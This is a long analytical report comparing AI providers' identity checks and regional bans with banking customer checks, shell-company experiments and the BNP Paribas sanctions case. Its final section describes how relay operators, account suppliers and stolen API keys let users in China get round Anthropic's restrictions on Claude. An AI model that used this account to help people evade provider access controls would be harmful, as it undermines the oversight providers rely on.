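Anthropic responded that it explicitly prohibits using its services in China or helping others do so. It said it enforces the ban with "continuous, evolving detection systems" and works with partners to find and ban accounts. The News International also reported that Anthropic requires user verification, blocks payments from Chinese banks and was stepping up its efforts against these workarounds. The article includes no reply from Ant or ByteDance, and Anthropic does not address either company's alleged conduct in its quoted statement.

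These reports are based on anonymous sources and do not say how many people took part. They cast some doubt on The Decoder's prediction that Chinese companies would keep relying on domestic models, because some of their engineers apparently wanted Claude Code enough to work around the ban.

### Accounts closed after verification

In October 2026, users with Russian passports began to complain on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified their identity. One said he was a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, which is on Anthropic's list. He used Claude for work. According to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), he lost access immediately after uploading his passport, two days after Anthropic had charged him for his subscription.

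Other Russian passport holders reported similar closures in Georgia and Armenia. One user could still export old conversations but could not send new requests, and appealed without success. A user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team said that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of policy violations and that staff had reviewed them. The letter did not name the violation. If accounts were closed immediately after the upload, as users say, the staff review must have been very quick or have happened before it.

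Anthropic asks only selected users for ID, so earlier activity may have prompted both the check and the closure, although the timing suggests the passport was the cause. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone was responsible, and noted that nobody had authenticated the letter. Anthropic's published rules do not exclude people by citizenship. Its help page lists creating an account from an unsupported location as one possible reason for a ban after verification, so someone who opened an account in Moscow and later moved to a supported country might still be banned.

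Chinese passport holders described less consistent results. EconoTimes reports that one subscriber passed a review with a Chinese passport but later lost access. Another passed on 31 October, faced a second review on 12 November and then lost the account. Others kept using Claude after checks that involved Chinese passports. An automatic ban on every Chinese passport would not produce this pattern. Anthropic may be combining the passport with other evidence or making inconsistent decisions.

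Some of the Chinese passport holders had paid for Claude for a year or more, and some said the checks interrupted their programming work. Users also complained that they could not correct the document type they had selected when Anthropic asked for a second ID, and that support pages kept redirecting them. Anthropic lets banned users appeal by logging in to their accounts and filling out a form. It had not commented on the Russian users' complaints when Meduza published its report on 29 October.

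These are people's own accounts, and those who lost access had more reason to post than those who passed without trouble. Some may have broken a rule they did not mention. But if the man in New Zealand described his situation accurately, and no other rule applied to him, Anthropic closed the account of a paying customer whom its regional policy allows.

### Privacy objections and Anthropic's replies

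An ID check also reduces the privacy of people who pass it. Anthropic changed its consumer privacy policy in July 2026 to describe the data it may collect. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* (2026) lists an image of the ID document, the details on it, a photo or video of the user and a template of the user's facial geometry. Some jurisdictions treat such templates as biometric data, which the law often protects more strictly. The change covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, while separate terms govern business and developer accounts.

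VPNCentral, which earns commissions through links on its site, asks how long the data stay in storage, which company handles them and what happens if a government demands them. A leaked face scan is a more lasting problem than a leaked password, which the user can replace.

Anthropic says that Persona holds the ID and selfie images and that it does not copy them to its own systems. Anthropic staff can view the records through Persona when they need to, for example to decide an appeal. The company says it collects the minimum data necessary, does not train models on it and does not share it for marketing. It makes an exception for valid legal demands, so it has not promised to keep the records from governments.

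Anthropic also says it uses verification data only to confirm who people are and to meet its legal and safety obligations. But it lets Persona use the data to improve Persona's fraud prevention, which goes beyond checking individual customers for Anthropic. Persona must delete the data within time limits set by Anthropic, but the help page does not give their length.

Forrester questions whether ordinary uses justify the intrusion of identity checks. Banks and hospitals have long checked identity before high-risk transactions, but asking a chatbot to summarise a sports team's strategy is closer to a web search. Forrester expects some users to switch to providers that do not ask for ID, or to run models on their own machines.

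### Why most flagged accounts can be honest

Even an accurate check can flag more honest users than prohibited ones, because there are far more honest users. In a hypothetical example, a provider has 10 million accounts, and prohibited users hold 50,000 of them (0.5%). Its check flags 90% of the prohibited accounts, or 45,000, and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, or 99,500.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
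|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited accounts | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Honest accounts | 99,500 | 9,850,500 | 9,950,000 |
| All accounts | 144,500 | 9,855,500 | 10,000,000 |

The check flags 45,000 prohibited accounts and 99,500 honest ones, so only 31% of its flags are correct. A provider that closed every flagged account would close more than two honest accounts for each prohibited one.

The provider can make its flags more reliable by checking only accounts that already look suspicious. Suppose it checks 100,000 such accounts, of which 20% belong to prohibited users. With the same error rates, it correctly flags 18,000 accounts and wrongly flags 800, so about 96% of its flags are now correct. But it catches only 18,000 of the 50,000 prohibited accounts, because it misses 2,000 of those it checks and never checks the other 30,000.

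But those error rates may not hold among suspicious accounts, because the honest users in that group resemble prohibited ones. For example, a Russian living abroad may keep a Russian phone number and use a VPN for privacy. If the check wrongly flagged 20% of honest users in the suspicious group, it would produce 16,000 wrong flags and 18,000 correct ones. A provider could therefore have a low error rate across all its customers but still often wrongly flag emigrants from the countries it excludes.

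Anthropic had published no total for identity checks or account closures by 12 November 2026, EconoTimes notes, so outsiders cannot calculate either figure. Those totals alone would not show how many closures were mistakes. A count of successful appeals would help, but it would leave out honest users who gave up and moved to another provider.

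## Field experiments on whether firms carry out identity checks

Researchers can pose as customers to measure how often customer checks fail, which OFAC's settlements and the complaints of banned Claude users do not show. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman did so on a large scale, first with firms that set up companies and later with banks.

### Asking for an untraceable company

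A shell company has no real business of its own, but it can hold a bank account and own property. Most serve legal purposes, such as holding assets, but criminals want the ones that nobody can trace to an owner. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, therefore expects firms that form companies to collect proof of the real owner's identity. If a firm doesn't collect it, the police may have no other way to identify the owner.

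In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe sending 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. They found the firms mainly through Google searches, and nearly half were in the United States. The emails came from 21 invented consultants who wanted to set up a company to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. In every email the consultant asked what the company would cost, and in nearly all of them the consultant also asked which identity documents the firm required. If a reply did not answer the question about documents, the researchers asked again.

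The researchers randomly assigned firms different versions of the email, so that any consistent difference in the replies would come from the wording. In the control version, the consultant lived in a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. In the corruption-risk version, the consultant lived in a country such as Uzbekistan or Guinea-Bissau and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism-risk version, the consultant was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned the FATF's identification rule, warned of penalties for breaking it, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

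A firm complied fully if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, and partially if it accepted an uncertified one. Of the firms that replied, including those that refused, 48% fell short of full compliance and 22% asked for no identification. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 2,034 replies offered to go ahead, and 616 of those (30%) asked for no identification.

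The failure rate was much lower as a share of all emails sent, including those that nobody answered. In the international sample, 8.4% of emails produced an offer of an untraceable company. But a criminal needs only one offer, and if each email had an independent 8.4% chance of success, a customer who wrote to 30 firms would have a 93% chance of receiving at least one.

The researchers also tested a separate sample of 1,722 American firms. About 77% did not reply, compared with 49% in the international sample, probably because many served only local customers. Of those that replied, 41.5% asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% internationally. Only 10 firms asked for a certified document.

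### Firms avoided risky customers but did not check them harder

The table gives the international results for the main versions of the email, taken from the full figures Zimmerman reports in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*.

| Version of the email | Emails | No ID required | Uncertified ID | Certified ID | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,118 | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
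| Mentions FATF rule | 391 | 9.0% | 16.4% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% |
| Mentions penalties | 383 | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| Offers extra payment | 381 | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |

Under FATF standards, a firm should examine a risky customer more closely than a safe one. The terrorism-risk customer would have had to write to about 18 firms on average to get an untraceable company, compared with 12 for the control customer. But most of the difference came from firms that ignored the email. Among those that replied, 37% asked the terrorism-risk customer for certified ID, hardly more than the 34% that asked the control customer. The corruption-risk customer also received fewer replies than the control customer, but had the same chance of getting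 a company without identification.

Telling firms about the rule made no clear difference. Findley and colleagues write that demands for certified ID fell "precipitously" when firms were offered extra money, from 18.9% of emails to 14.2%. But offers with no ID requirement also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%, so the money did not make an untraceable company easier to buy.

In the American sample, some emails said that the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, enforced disclosure of owners. Sharman (2014), in a blog post also titled *Global Shell Games*, acknowledges that this was false. The claim still reduced offers without identification from 11.1% of emails to 7.6%. The share of firms asking for certified ID stayed at 0.4%, so the claim deterred some firms from dealing with the customer but did not lead more of them to run a proper check.

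Not replying takes a firm little effort, but it also turns away honest customers. A real Lebanese consultant who worked for a charity in Saudi Arabia would have been ignored like the invented one, with no chance to clear up the suspicion by sending a passport.

### Tax havens did better than rich countries

In the experiment, firms in tax havens asked the most questions, although most people would expect them to ask the fewest. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) breaks down the replies to the control email by type of country, using mostly firms outside the United States. The rich countries in this breakdown are members of the OECD, a group of mainly wealthy economies.

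| Reply to the control email | Rich countries | Tax havens | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ID required | 13.7% | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| Uncertified ID | 15.1% | 15.7% | 18.1% |
| Certified ID | 14.1% | 39.8% | 9.9% |
| Refused | 12.3% | 5.7% | 12.9% |
| No reply | 44.7% | 34.8% | 51.1% |

Firms in tax havens asked for certified ID almost three times as often as firms in rich countries. They also answered more of the emails, so their stricter checks didn't depend on turning foreigners away.

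Firms in developing countries were less likely than those in rich countries to offer a company without requiring any ID, but also less likely to ask for a certified document. Across all versions of the email, 55.6% of replies from developing countries fell short of full compliance, compared with 51.2% from rich countries and 35.5% from tax havens.

Allred and colleagues had expected tax havens to do well because they earn much of their income from forming companies and have little international power, so a FATF blacklisting could seriously harm them. Firms in the havens were also more aware of the global standards, which about 70% of all firms surveyed after the experiment did not know. The United States, by contrast, did not license or regulate the firms that form companies.

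The FATF grades countries on their rules, but its grades for identifying company owners explained less than 4% of the variation in firms' behaviour. A seller that judged a corporate customer's documents by the reputation of the country they came from could easily trust the wrong ones.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 emails. Although many governments had tightened their ownership rules in the intervening decade, offers with no ID requirement rose from 8.7% of emails to 10%, and requests for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Findley and colleagues are cautious about this apparent decline in compliance because the second list of firms differed from the first, but they found no sign of improvement.

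### Banks and the risk-based approach

Firms that form companies can be one-person businesses, whereas banks have compliance departments and face large fines. For the later experiment, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (*Behavioral Institutionalism*, 2021) compiled contact details for roughly 5,000 banks and branches from the records of SWIFT, the network that carries messages about international payments. They wrote to each one three times, three months apart, to ask about opening an account for a company.

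This time the researchers used real companies, which they had set up in places that banks should regard as posing different levels of risk, including Australia, New Zealand, Britain, Delaware, the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh. They also formed a trust in Pakistan to suggest a risk of terrorist financing. They avoided false statements, partly because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, but did not mention that the emails were part of a study. Some emails cited the rules on identifying owners, while others said that the owner would not reveal his identity. The researchers also varied the company's turnover, from $500,000 to $30 million, to see whether banks would relax the rules for a richer customer.

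The banks sent 3,532 replies to 15,563 emails, a rate of 22.7%. Most differences in risk had little effect on whether a bank replied, refused or asked for the owner's ID. The larger turnover made no significant difference. But the demand for secrecy and the link to Pakistan led to more refusals and to fewer offers of an account, both with and without proper identification. Much like the company-formation firms, banks reacted to an obvious warning by turning the customer away instead of checking more carefully.

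Before the experiment, 116 scholars of international political economy had predicted that banks would be highly sensitive to risk. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, suggest that the banks were following routines. A clerk with a standard reply for new corporate customers can send it to everyone, whatever is in the email. This explanation fits the banks' lack of response to money better than greed does, since a greedy bank should have preferred the $30 million customer.

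### What an email can and cannot measure

Because the researchers chose the firms and wrote the applications, they could calculate a failure rate that included failures no authority would have noticed. Random assignment also let them identify which facts about a customer change the outcome, which is nearly impossible to work out from enforcement records. Researchers have since bought access from relays in a similar way to test what the relays deliver.

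However, a firm that asks for no identification in its first email might still demand a passport before it files the papers. Allred and colleagues respond by citing an earlier test in which Sharman followed 45 firms through to the final step and formed three companies, in Nevada, Britain and the Seychelles. None of the 45 changed its requirements during the process. This supports using first replies to judge what company formation firms require, but it is weaker evidence about banks, which may send everyone the same list of documents and assess the risk only when the documents arrive. If so, the bank experiment underestimates how much attention banks give to risk.

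Other errors run in the opposite direction and make firms look more compliant than they are. The researchers counted a firm as compliant when it asked for the right document. They did not test whether firms would detect forged passports, or real passports belonging to people standing in for the owner. A firm could therefore be rated fully compliant and still form a company for a criminal who paid somebody else to apply. The study also covered only company-formation firms that anybody could find online, and less visible firms may have complied less often.

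The unanswered emails are harder to interpret because some firms may have ignored them out of wariness about the customer. To check, the researchers sent harmless questions to the company-formation firms that had not replied, and fewer than 5% in the international sample answered. In a similar check before the bank experiment, about 75% of banks ignored a routine question about whether they served international customers. Most of the silence was probably ordinary neglect of foreign email. This neglect should not explain differences between versions of the email, since random assignment makes it equally likely for each.

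### Money seized and money deterred

Other researchers have tried to judge customer checks by their results. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze much less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. In 2020 the policy researcher Ronald Pol estimated that the whole anti-money-laundering system had an effect of less than 0.1% on criminal finances, and that compliance cost more than a hundred times the amount recovered.

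Little can be inferred about deterrence from these estimates. A drug dealer who keeps cash in a warehouse because no bank will accept it has been seriously inconvenienced, even though the authorities have seized nothing. Perfect identity checks would also leave very little dirty money in the financial system to seize. An AI provider's count of banned accounts is similarly ambiguous, since it could rise because the provider is catching more prohibited users or because it is admitting more of them.

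The experiments avoid part of this problem by measuring what happens to people who apply, but they don't capture anyone who never applied because they expected to have to show a passport. If that expectation deters many criminals, a system in which 22% of replies ask for no ID could still prevent some crime, though criminals would presumably learn which firms are lenient.

### Registers that do not record the owner

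A public register of beneficial owners would help Anthropic apply its ownership rule if the entries were true. In 2022 Findley and colleagues noted that the British register required no proof and listed a "Mr Jesus Christ" living in "Heaven" as an owner. Britain began requiring directors and owners to verify their identities in November 2025. This should remove invented people from the register, but not real people standing in for someone else.

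The United States, by contrast, has dropped most of its requirements for companies to report their owners. The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, required about 32 million companies to report their owners to FinCEN from January 2024, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. The requirement still applies to about 20,000 foreign companies registered to do business there, but they do not have to report owners who are US persons.

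FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and said it would delete the information US persons had already supplied. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would relieve millions of law-abiding business owners "without compromising our national security" (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

The exemption depends on where a company was formed, regardless of who owns it. A subsidiary that a Chinese firm forms in Delaware doesn't have to report its parent, even though Anthropic's ownership rule excludes such customers. A Chinese company that registers to do business in Delaware must still report its Chinese owners. Banks must still ask corporate customers about their owners, but FinCEN has said it will revise that rule too.

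Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. They argue that FinCEN had no authority to exempt nearly everyone Congress meant to cover. A victory for the states would help investigators more than AI companies, because Congress reserved the database for government agencies and, with the customer's consent, financial institutions that have to check their customers.

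## Nested bank accounts and the BNP Paribas case

In an international payment, one bank often knows the customer while another has to enforce US sanctions. The second bank relies on the payment message for information about the customer, and for years the first bank could leave that information out. BNP Paribas, the largest bank in France, did so deliberately to move billions of dollars for clients in Sudan, Cuba and Iran.

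### One payment, three banks

A correspondent account is an account that one bank holds at another to make payments for its own customers. Banks abroad need such accounts in the United States to pay in dollars. Dollar payments made up about half the value of transfers over the SWIFT network in December 2022, according to CPMI (2023), a committee of central banks that studies payment systems.

The Global Treasurer's *SWIFT Message MT202 COV* (2009) uses the example of Mr Big, a customer of Bank A in Brussels, who owes $10,500 to Mr Small, a customer of Bank B in London. In the simplest case, both banks have dollar accounts at Bank C in New York. Bank A takes the money from Mr Big's account and sends Bank C a message. Bank C moves $10,500 from Bank A's account to Bank B's and passes the message on to Bank B, which credits Mr Small.

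| Bank | Whom it has checked | What it learns from others |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A, Brussels | Mr Big | Mr Small's name and account, from Mr Big |
| Bank C, New York | Bank A and Bank B | Both men's names, from the message |
| Bank B, London | Mr Small | Mr Big's name, from the message |

Now suppose Ms Gray banks with Bank N, a small bank that has no account in New York but keeps dollars at Bank A. When she pays Mr Small, Bank N sends the payment through Bank A's New York account. That account is then nested, meaning that another institution is using it without having been vetted by the bank that provides it. If every bank copies the names into its message, Bank C can still check Ms Gray's name against the sanctions list. If Bank A sends the payment as its own, Bank C sees only Bank A paying Mr Small, with no mention of Ms Gray or Bank N.

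Nesting is legal and often useful, because a small bank may have no other way to make payments abroad. Smaller crypto services similarly use accounts at large exchanges.

### Sudan's dollars in Geneva

BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014 to conspiring to violate US sanctions. According to the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true, the United States imposed an embargo on Sudan in 1997. Shortly afterwards, BNP's Geneva subsidiary became the only European correspondent of a Sudanese government-owned bank that was on OFAC's main sanctions list. The government bank told Sudan's major commercial banks to use the Geneva subsidiary too. By 2006, the subsidiary's letters of credit, a bank's promises to pay for traded goods, covered about a quarter of Sudan's exports and a fifth of its imports. Most were in dollars, so the payments had to pass through the United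 States.

American banks run filters that search payment messages for the names of sanctioned people, companies and countries. Sudanese clients often asked BNP's staff in Geneva to leave their names out of these messages. Until 2004, BNP's written policy was that staff should not name Sudanese entities on messages to American banks "in any case". Staff stamped some of the clients' instructions with a warning about the US embargo and then processed them. OFAC found that some BNP businesses also replaced the names of sanctioned parties with BNP's own name or bank code.

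BNP's Geneva office also routed payments through what its staff called "satellite banks", independent banks outside both Sudan and the United States. A Sudanese bank first transferred dollars from its BNP account to a satellite bank's BNP account in Geneva. Because the money stayed within BNP, the transfer didn't pass through New York. The satellite bank then paid the final recipient through an American bank, without mentioning Sudan. The Geneva staff often arranged with the satellite banks to wait a day or two between the two steps, so that investigators would have trouble connecting them.

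BNP knew who its customers were. The forms for opening some satellite banks' accounts even gave the purpose as "facilitating transfers of funds in USD for Sudanese banks". Better identity checks in Geneva would have made no difference, because BNP was keeping what it knew from the American banks.

The filters did work when names reached them. In February 2006, back-office staff mistakenly mentioned Cuban clients in three payments, and American banks blocked all three. BNP then removed the references to Cuba and resent the money as a lump sum through an unaffiliated American bank, which did not know that it had already blocked some of the money.

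### What BNP's staff knew

In August 2005 a senior compliance officer in Geneva warned colleagues that nine Arab banks were clearing dollars only for Sudanese banks, and that "we are circumventing the US embargo". Compliance officers arranged a meeting with senior executives the next month. An executive from Paris dismissed their concerns and asked that nobody take minutes.

Several employees later said they had believed that US sanctions did not apply to foreign banks. A legal opinion from October 2004 gave them some basis for this. It stated that sanctions covered any dollar payment cleared in the United States, but suggested that BNP might escape a penalty if it used an American bank it did not own. BNP moved most of Geneva's Sudanese payments from its own New York branch to such a bank, and hid the clients' involvement from that bank as well.

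That defence became much harder to maintain in 2006. Lawyers warned BNP in new opinions that sanctions could apply no matter which bank cleared the payments, and that leaving out names to avoid sanctions could be a crime. In July BNP adopted a policy acknowledging that foreign banks had to take US sanctions into account for dollar payments. Its senior compliance staff nevertheless approved further business with Sudan that month. An email about the decision mentioned the "significant" commercial stakes. BNP stopped the dollar payments in June 2007, after OFAC asked it to investigate them.

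The sums in the plea reflect what BNP could no longer claim to have misunderstood.

| Business | Period counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan | July 2006 to June 2007 | About $6.4 billion |
| Cuba | October 2004 to early 2010 | About $1.747 billion |
| Iranian-controlled company registered in Dubai | December 2011 to November 2012 | About $586 million |
| Iranian oil company | 2009 | About $100 million |

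These amounts add up to the $8.83 billion in the plea, so that total leaves out the payments BNP processed for Sudan from 2002 until July 2006.

BNP agreed to forfeit roughly the same sum and pay a $140 million fine. Together, these penalties come to about $1.02 per dollar of payments counted, more than double the rate for any self-reporting firm in OFAC's nine online cases. The bank also had to dismiss 13 employees and accept a temporary suspension from converting foreign currency into dollars in New York, according to IBTimes UK's *BNP Paribas Pays $9bn and Pleads Guilty to Violating US Sanctions*.

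BNP's slow cooperation added to its punishment. The bank handed over no meaningful records from Geneva until May 2013, more than three years after prosecutors first contacted it, and it heavily redacted those records because of Swiss secrecy law. The US Department of Justice said the delay had made it harder to charge the satellite banks and the individuals responsible.

### The cover-payment gap

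BNP hid some clients by using cover payments, an ordinary method that happened to keep customers' names from American banks. Suppose that Bank B, Mr Small's bank in London, keeps its dollars at a fourth bank, Bank D in New York. Bank A sends two messages. In the first, sent directly to Bank B, it names both men and instructs Bank B to pay Mr Small. In the second, it instructs Bank C to send $10,500 to Bank B's account at Bank D, to cover what Bank A now owes.

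Before the reform, the second message did not include the men's names, so Bank C saw one bank paying another and had no names to compare with the sanctions list. Most banks had honest reasons to use the method. *Due diligence and transparency regarding cover payment messages* (2009), by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank supervisors, explains that the method reduced costs and avoided delays between time zones. Mr Small could have his money before the banks had settled with each other.

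By then regulators knew that some banks were deliberately hiding customers' names. Finextra's *BIS releases new cover payments guidelines* describes court documents stating that the British bank Lloyds removed customers' details from payment messages, which let through more than $350 million that American banks might otherwise have stopped.

Two banking industry groups, the Wolfsberg Group and the Clearing House Association, proposed a new message format, which SWIFT introduced in November 2009 as MT 202 COV. The message to Bank C now had to include the payer's and recipient's details from the message to London, and SWIFT would reject it if a required field was blank. Bank C could then screen both names against its own country's list, which might be longer than the lists in Belgium or Britain.

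The format can require a name but can't ensure that it is true. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision left it to the payer's bank to verify the customer, and expected middle banks to check afterwards for "manifestly meaningless" entries. It acknowledged that a middle bank usually can't judge whether a payment is suspicious, because it doesn't know the people involved. A dishonest bank could also use another message type that doesn't require the names of the people involved. The Basel Committee told banks not to do this, as did US guidance circulated by the NCUA, the credit union regulator.

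Under the new format, a bank could no longer hide a client by leaving a field blank. It had to enter something false or misuse another format. But the new format would not have exposed a satellite bank that entered its own name as the payer.

An accurate name can also help other banks find information that the message lacks. BNP's records showed that its client in Dubai belonged entirely to an Iranian energy group, yet BNP kept making dollar payments for it until November 2012. A British bank blocked one of the client's payments in December 2011 because of the company's ties to Iran. The next month, an American branch of a German bank rejected another after its own research showed that the company was "controlled from Iran".

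### What banks must find out about nested accounts

Most of the US rules on these accounts predate the BNP plea. Section 312 of the USA PATRIOT Act requires American banks to assess the money-laundering risk of each foreign bank that holds an account with them and to review the account's activity periodically. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, explains that a bank assesses this risk by considering the foreign bank's business, markets, supervision and record on money laundering, as well as the account's purpose.

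Stricter rules apply to some foreign banks, including those with offshore licences. An American bank has to find out whether such a customer lets other foreign banks use its account. If so, it must take reasonable steps to learn what it needs to know about those banks, including their identities where appropriate. If the customer's shares are not publicly traded, the American bank must also identify anyone who owns 10% or more of it, compared with 25% for ordinary companies. If the American bank can't complete these checks, its options include refusing to open the account, suspending transactions and closing the account.

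American banks may not hold correspondent accounts for foreign shell banks, which have no physical presence in any country. A local agent or a few junior staff do not count as a presence under FATF standards. FFIEC's *BSA/AML Examination Manual* (2023) describes an exception for shell banks that belong to a properly supervised banking group. A correspondent bank must also check that its customers don't let shell banks use their accounts, since this nesting could give a shell bank indirect access to the correspondent bank.

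FATF's *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016) says there is "no expectation, intention or requirement" that a correspondent bank investigate every customer of its customers. Instead, it should understand what kinds of customers the foreign bank serves, monitor the payments, and ask about any that look unusual. It might ask who owns a company, where its money came from or why it made a payment. The foreign bank has to disclose any nested banks, and the correspondent bank needs ways to detect undisclosed ones.

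When a foreign bank's customers can use its correspondent account directly, for example by writing cheques on it, the FATF also expects the correspondent bank to be able to identify those customers and to satisfy itself that the foreign bank has checked them.

US regulators likewise say that banks have no general duty to vet a foreign bank's customers. But many banks felt that regulators expected it anyway, according to National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Remind Banks About Correspondent Banking and BSA/AML Compliance*.

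The examiners' manual gives two main warning signs of nested activity:

- payments to or from countries where the foreign bank has no known business
- a total number and value of payments far above what the bank expected from that customer

The first sign would not have helped much against the satellite banks, because the messages did not mention Sudan. The second might have helped if the satellite banks' American correspondents had realistic estimates of how many dollars those banks needed for their own customers.

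### Banks that closed accounts instead

A correspondent bank can avoid the work of checking by closing the account. The FATF calls it "de-risking" when banks drop whole countries or classes of customer to avoid risk instead of managing it.

The CPMI used SWIFT data to track the number of active correspondents from 2011 to 2022. It counted each bank once for every pair of countries the bank served, so the figures measure connections more than separate banks.

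| Region | Fall, all currencies | Fall, US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Melanesia (includes Fiji and Vanuatu) | 62.6% | 76.0% |
| Polynesia (includes Samoa and Tonga) | 54.0% | 65.5% |
| Caribbean | 52.1% | 50.7% |
| South America | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| Southern Asia | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Western Europe | 31.4% | 37.6% |
| Western Africa | 22.5% | 29.6% |
| Northern America | 19.4% | 19.1% |

De-risking explains only part of this decline. Western Europe lost a larger share of its connections than Western Africa, which suggests that banks weren't only leaving countries with weak controls. The FATF found that banks also closed accounts because they earned too little, feared large fines, or wrongly thought they had to vet their customers' customers. Small economies are vulnerable to closures over low earnings, because a bank has to check a foreign bank in Tonga even if it sends very few payments.

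Western Europe still had more than 22,000 connections in 2022, while Micronesia had 23. In many Pacific countries, money that workers abroad send home contributes more than 40% of national income, according to The Star's *World Bank approves $68 million cross-border bank lifeline for remote Pacific Islands* (2024). Nauru and the Marshall Islands were then about to lose their last international banks. The World Bank project is meant to keep payments moving if a country loses its last connection. It took effect in April 2025 and now covers seven countries, according to the Pacific Islands Forum's *CBR Project 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

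The lost connections also hurt companies that had nothing to do with money laundering. In *Broken Relationships*, Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues studied exporters in emerging Europe whose local banks had lost correspondent banks. The exporters, especially small and medium-sized ones, sold much less abroad, and domestic sales made up only part of the loss. They employed fewer people, and some closed.

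In 2023 the US Treasury named three groups hit hard by de-risking: smaller money-transfer businesses, charities working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that send few payments. Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first De-Risking Strategy* notes that the Treasury considers indiscriminate closures inconsistent with the risk-based approach in US law. Just Security's *Treasury Is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-Risking* argues that the worst cases arise when nearly every bank rejects the same customers, as happened to Somali-American money-transfer firms. Each bank might have a defensible reason, but together the rejections leave these customers without a bank.

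De-risking can also make payments harder to trace. The FATF warns that de-risking may push money into less regulated channels. A small bank that loses its account in New York may instead send payments through another foreign bank's account, which adds a nested account.

### How far the comparison with AI models goes

A provider selling model access through other companies' products is in much the same position as Bank C in New York.

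| Banking | Model access |
|---|---|
| Correspondent bank in New York | Provider |
| Foreign bank with an account there | Maker of a wrapper |
| The foreign bank's customer | The wrapper's user |
| Undisclosed nested bank | Relay |
| Correspondent account that customers use directly | Service that gives its customers direct access to a model |
| Payment message | API request |
| De-risking | Refusing a whole country or class of users |

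OpenAI's November 2026 approval rule draws a similar line to the FATF's, because it also asks more of services whose customers get direct access.

The examiners' warning sign about volume also works well for AI providers, which can compare an app's traffic with the number of users its developer claims. The warning sign about countries is less useful because requests usually come from the app's server, wherever the users are.

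The comparison fails because a request to a model usually has no required field for the person who wrote it. A cross-border payment has required fields for the payer and the recipient, so Bank C can screen Mr Big's name even though it has never met him.

A provider could require apps to send a user's name or country with each request. It could do this alone, whereas the banks needed industry-wide agreement. But the payer's bank has a legal duty to verify the name it sends, while the maker of a contract-review app generally has no such duty and may know its users only by email address. The rule would also give the provider personal information about many honest users, linked to their requests. A relay could fill the new fields with invented people, and the provider would have no equivalent of the payer's bank to ask about them.

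## The resale of Claude in China and of stolen API keys

A relay sends a Chinese programmer's requests to Anthropic through accounts the relay controls, much as the satellite banks sent Sudanese payments through New York under their own names. Buyers need neither a VPN nor a foreign card. They pay in yuan through ordinary Chinese payment apps, often at a small fraction of Anthropic's price. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 instead resold access using keys stolen from companies that had legitimately passed Microsoft's checks.

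### Suppliers, relay operators and buyers

The most detailed description of the Chinese market is *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026), by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab. Qian draws on public discussions among developers, desk research and informal conversations, and divides the trade into three layers.

The first consists of suppliers. Some register Claude accounts in bulk or buy them from other people. Others provide foreign phone numbers for the text-message check, or payment cards that work for billing abroad. A few specialists study Anthropic's software for changes in how it detects abuse.

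The relay operator in the middle runs the server, collects the money, spreads customers' requests over a pool of accounts and replaces any that Anthropic closes.

The buyers include students, professors, hobbyists, programmers and companies, as well as smaller resellers who buy wholesale. Many want Claude for writing code, and academics and engineers in China told WIRED that they preferred it to Chinese models for this (*How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, 2026). People in China can generally keep a ChatGPT account with a VPN, a foreign phone number and a foreign card, but Claude users who take the same precautions often report sudden suspensions. Relays give professional users steadier access. People who only want to try Claude tend to buy a ready-made account and accept that Anthropic may soon close it, according to the Vietnamese anti-fraud group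 Chongluadao's (2026) retelling of WIRED's report.

A large company may not need a relay. Ant worked around the restrictions by giving its employees corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*.

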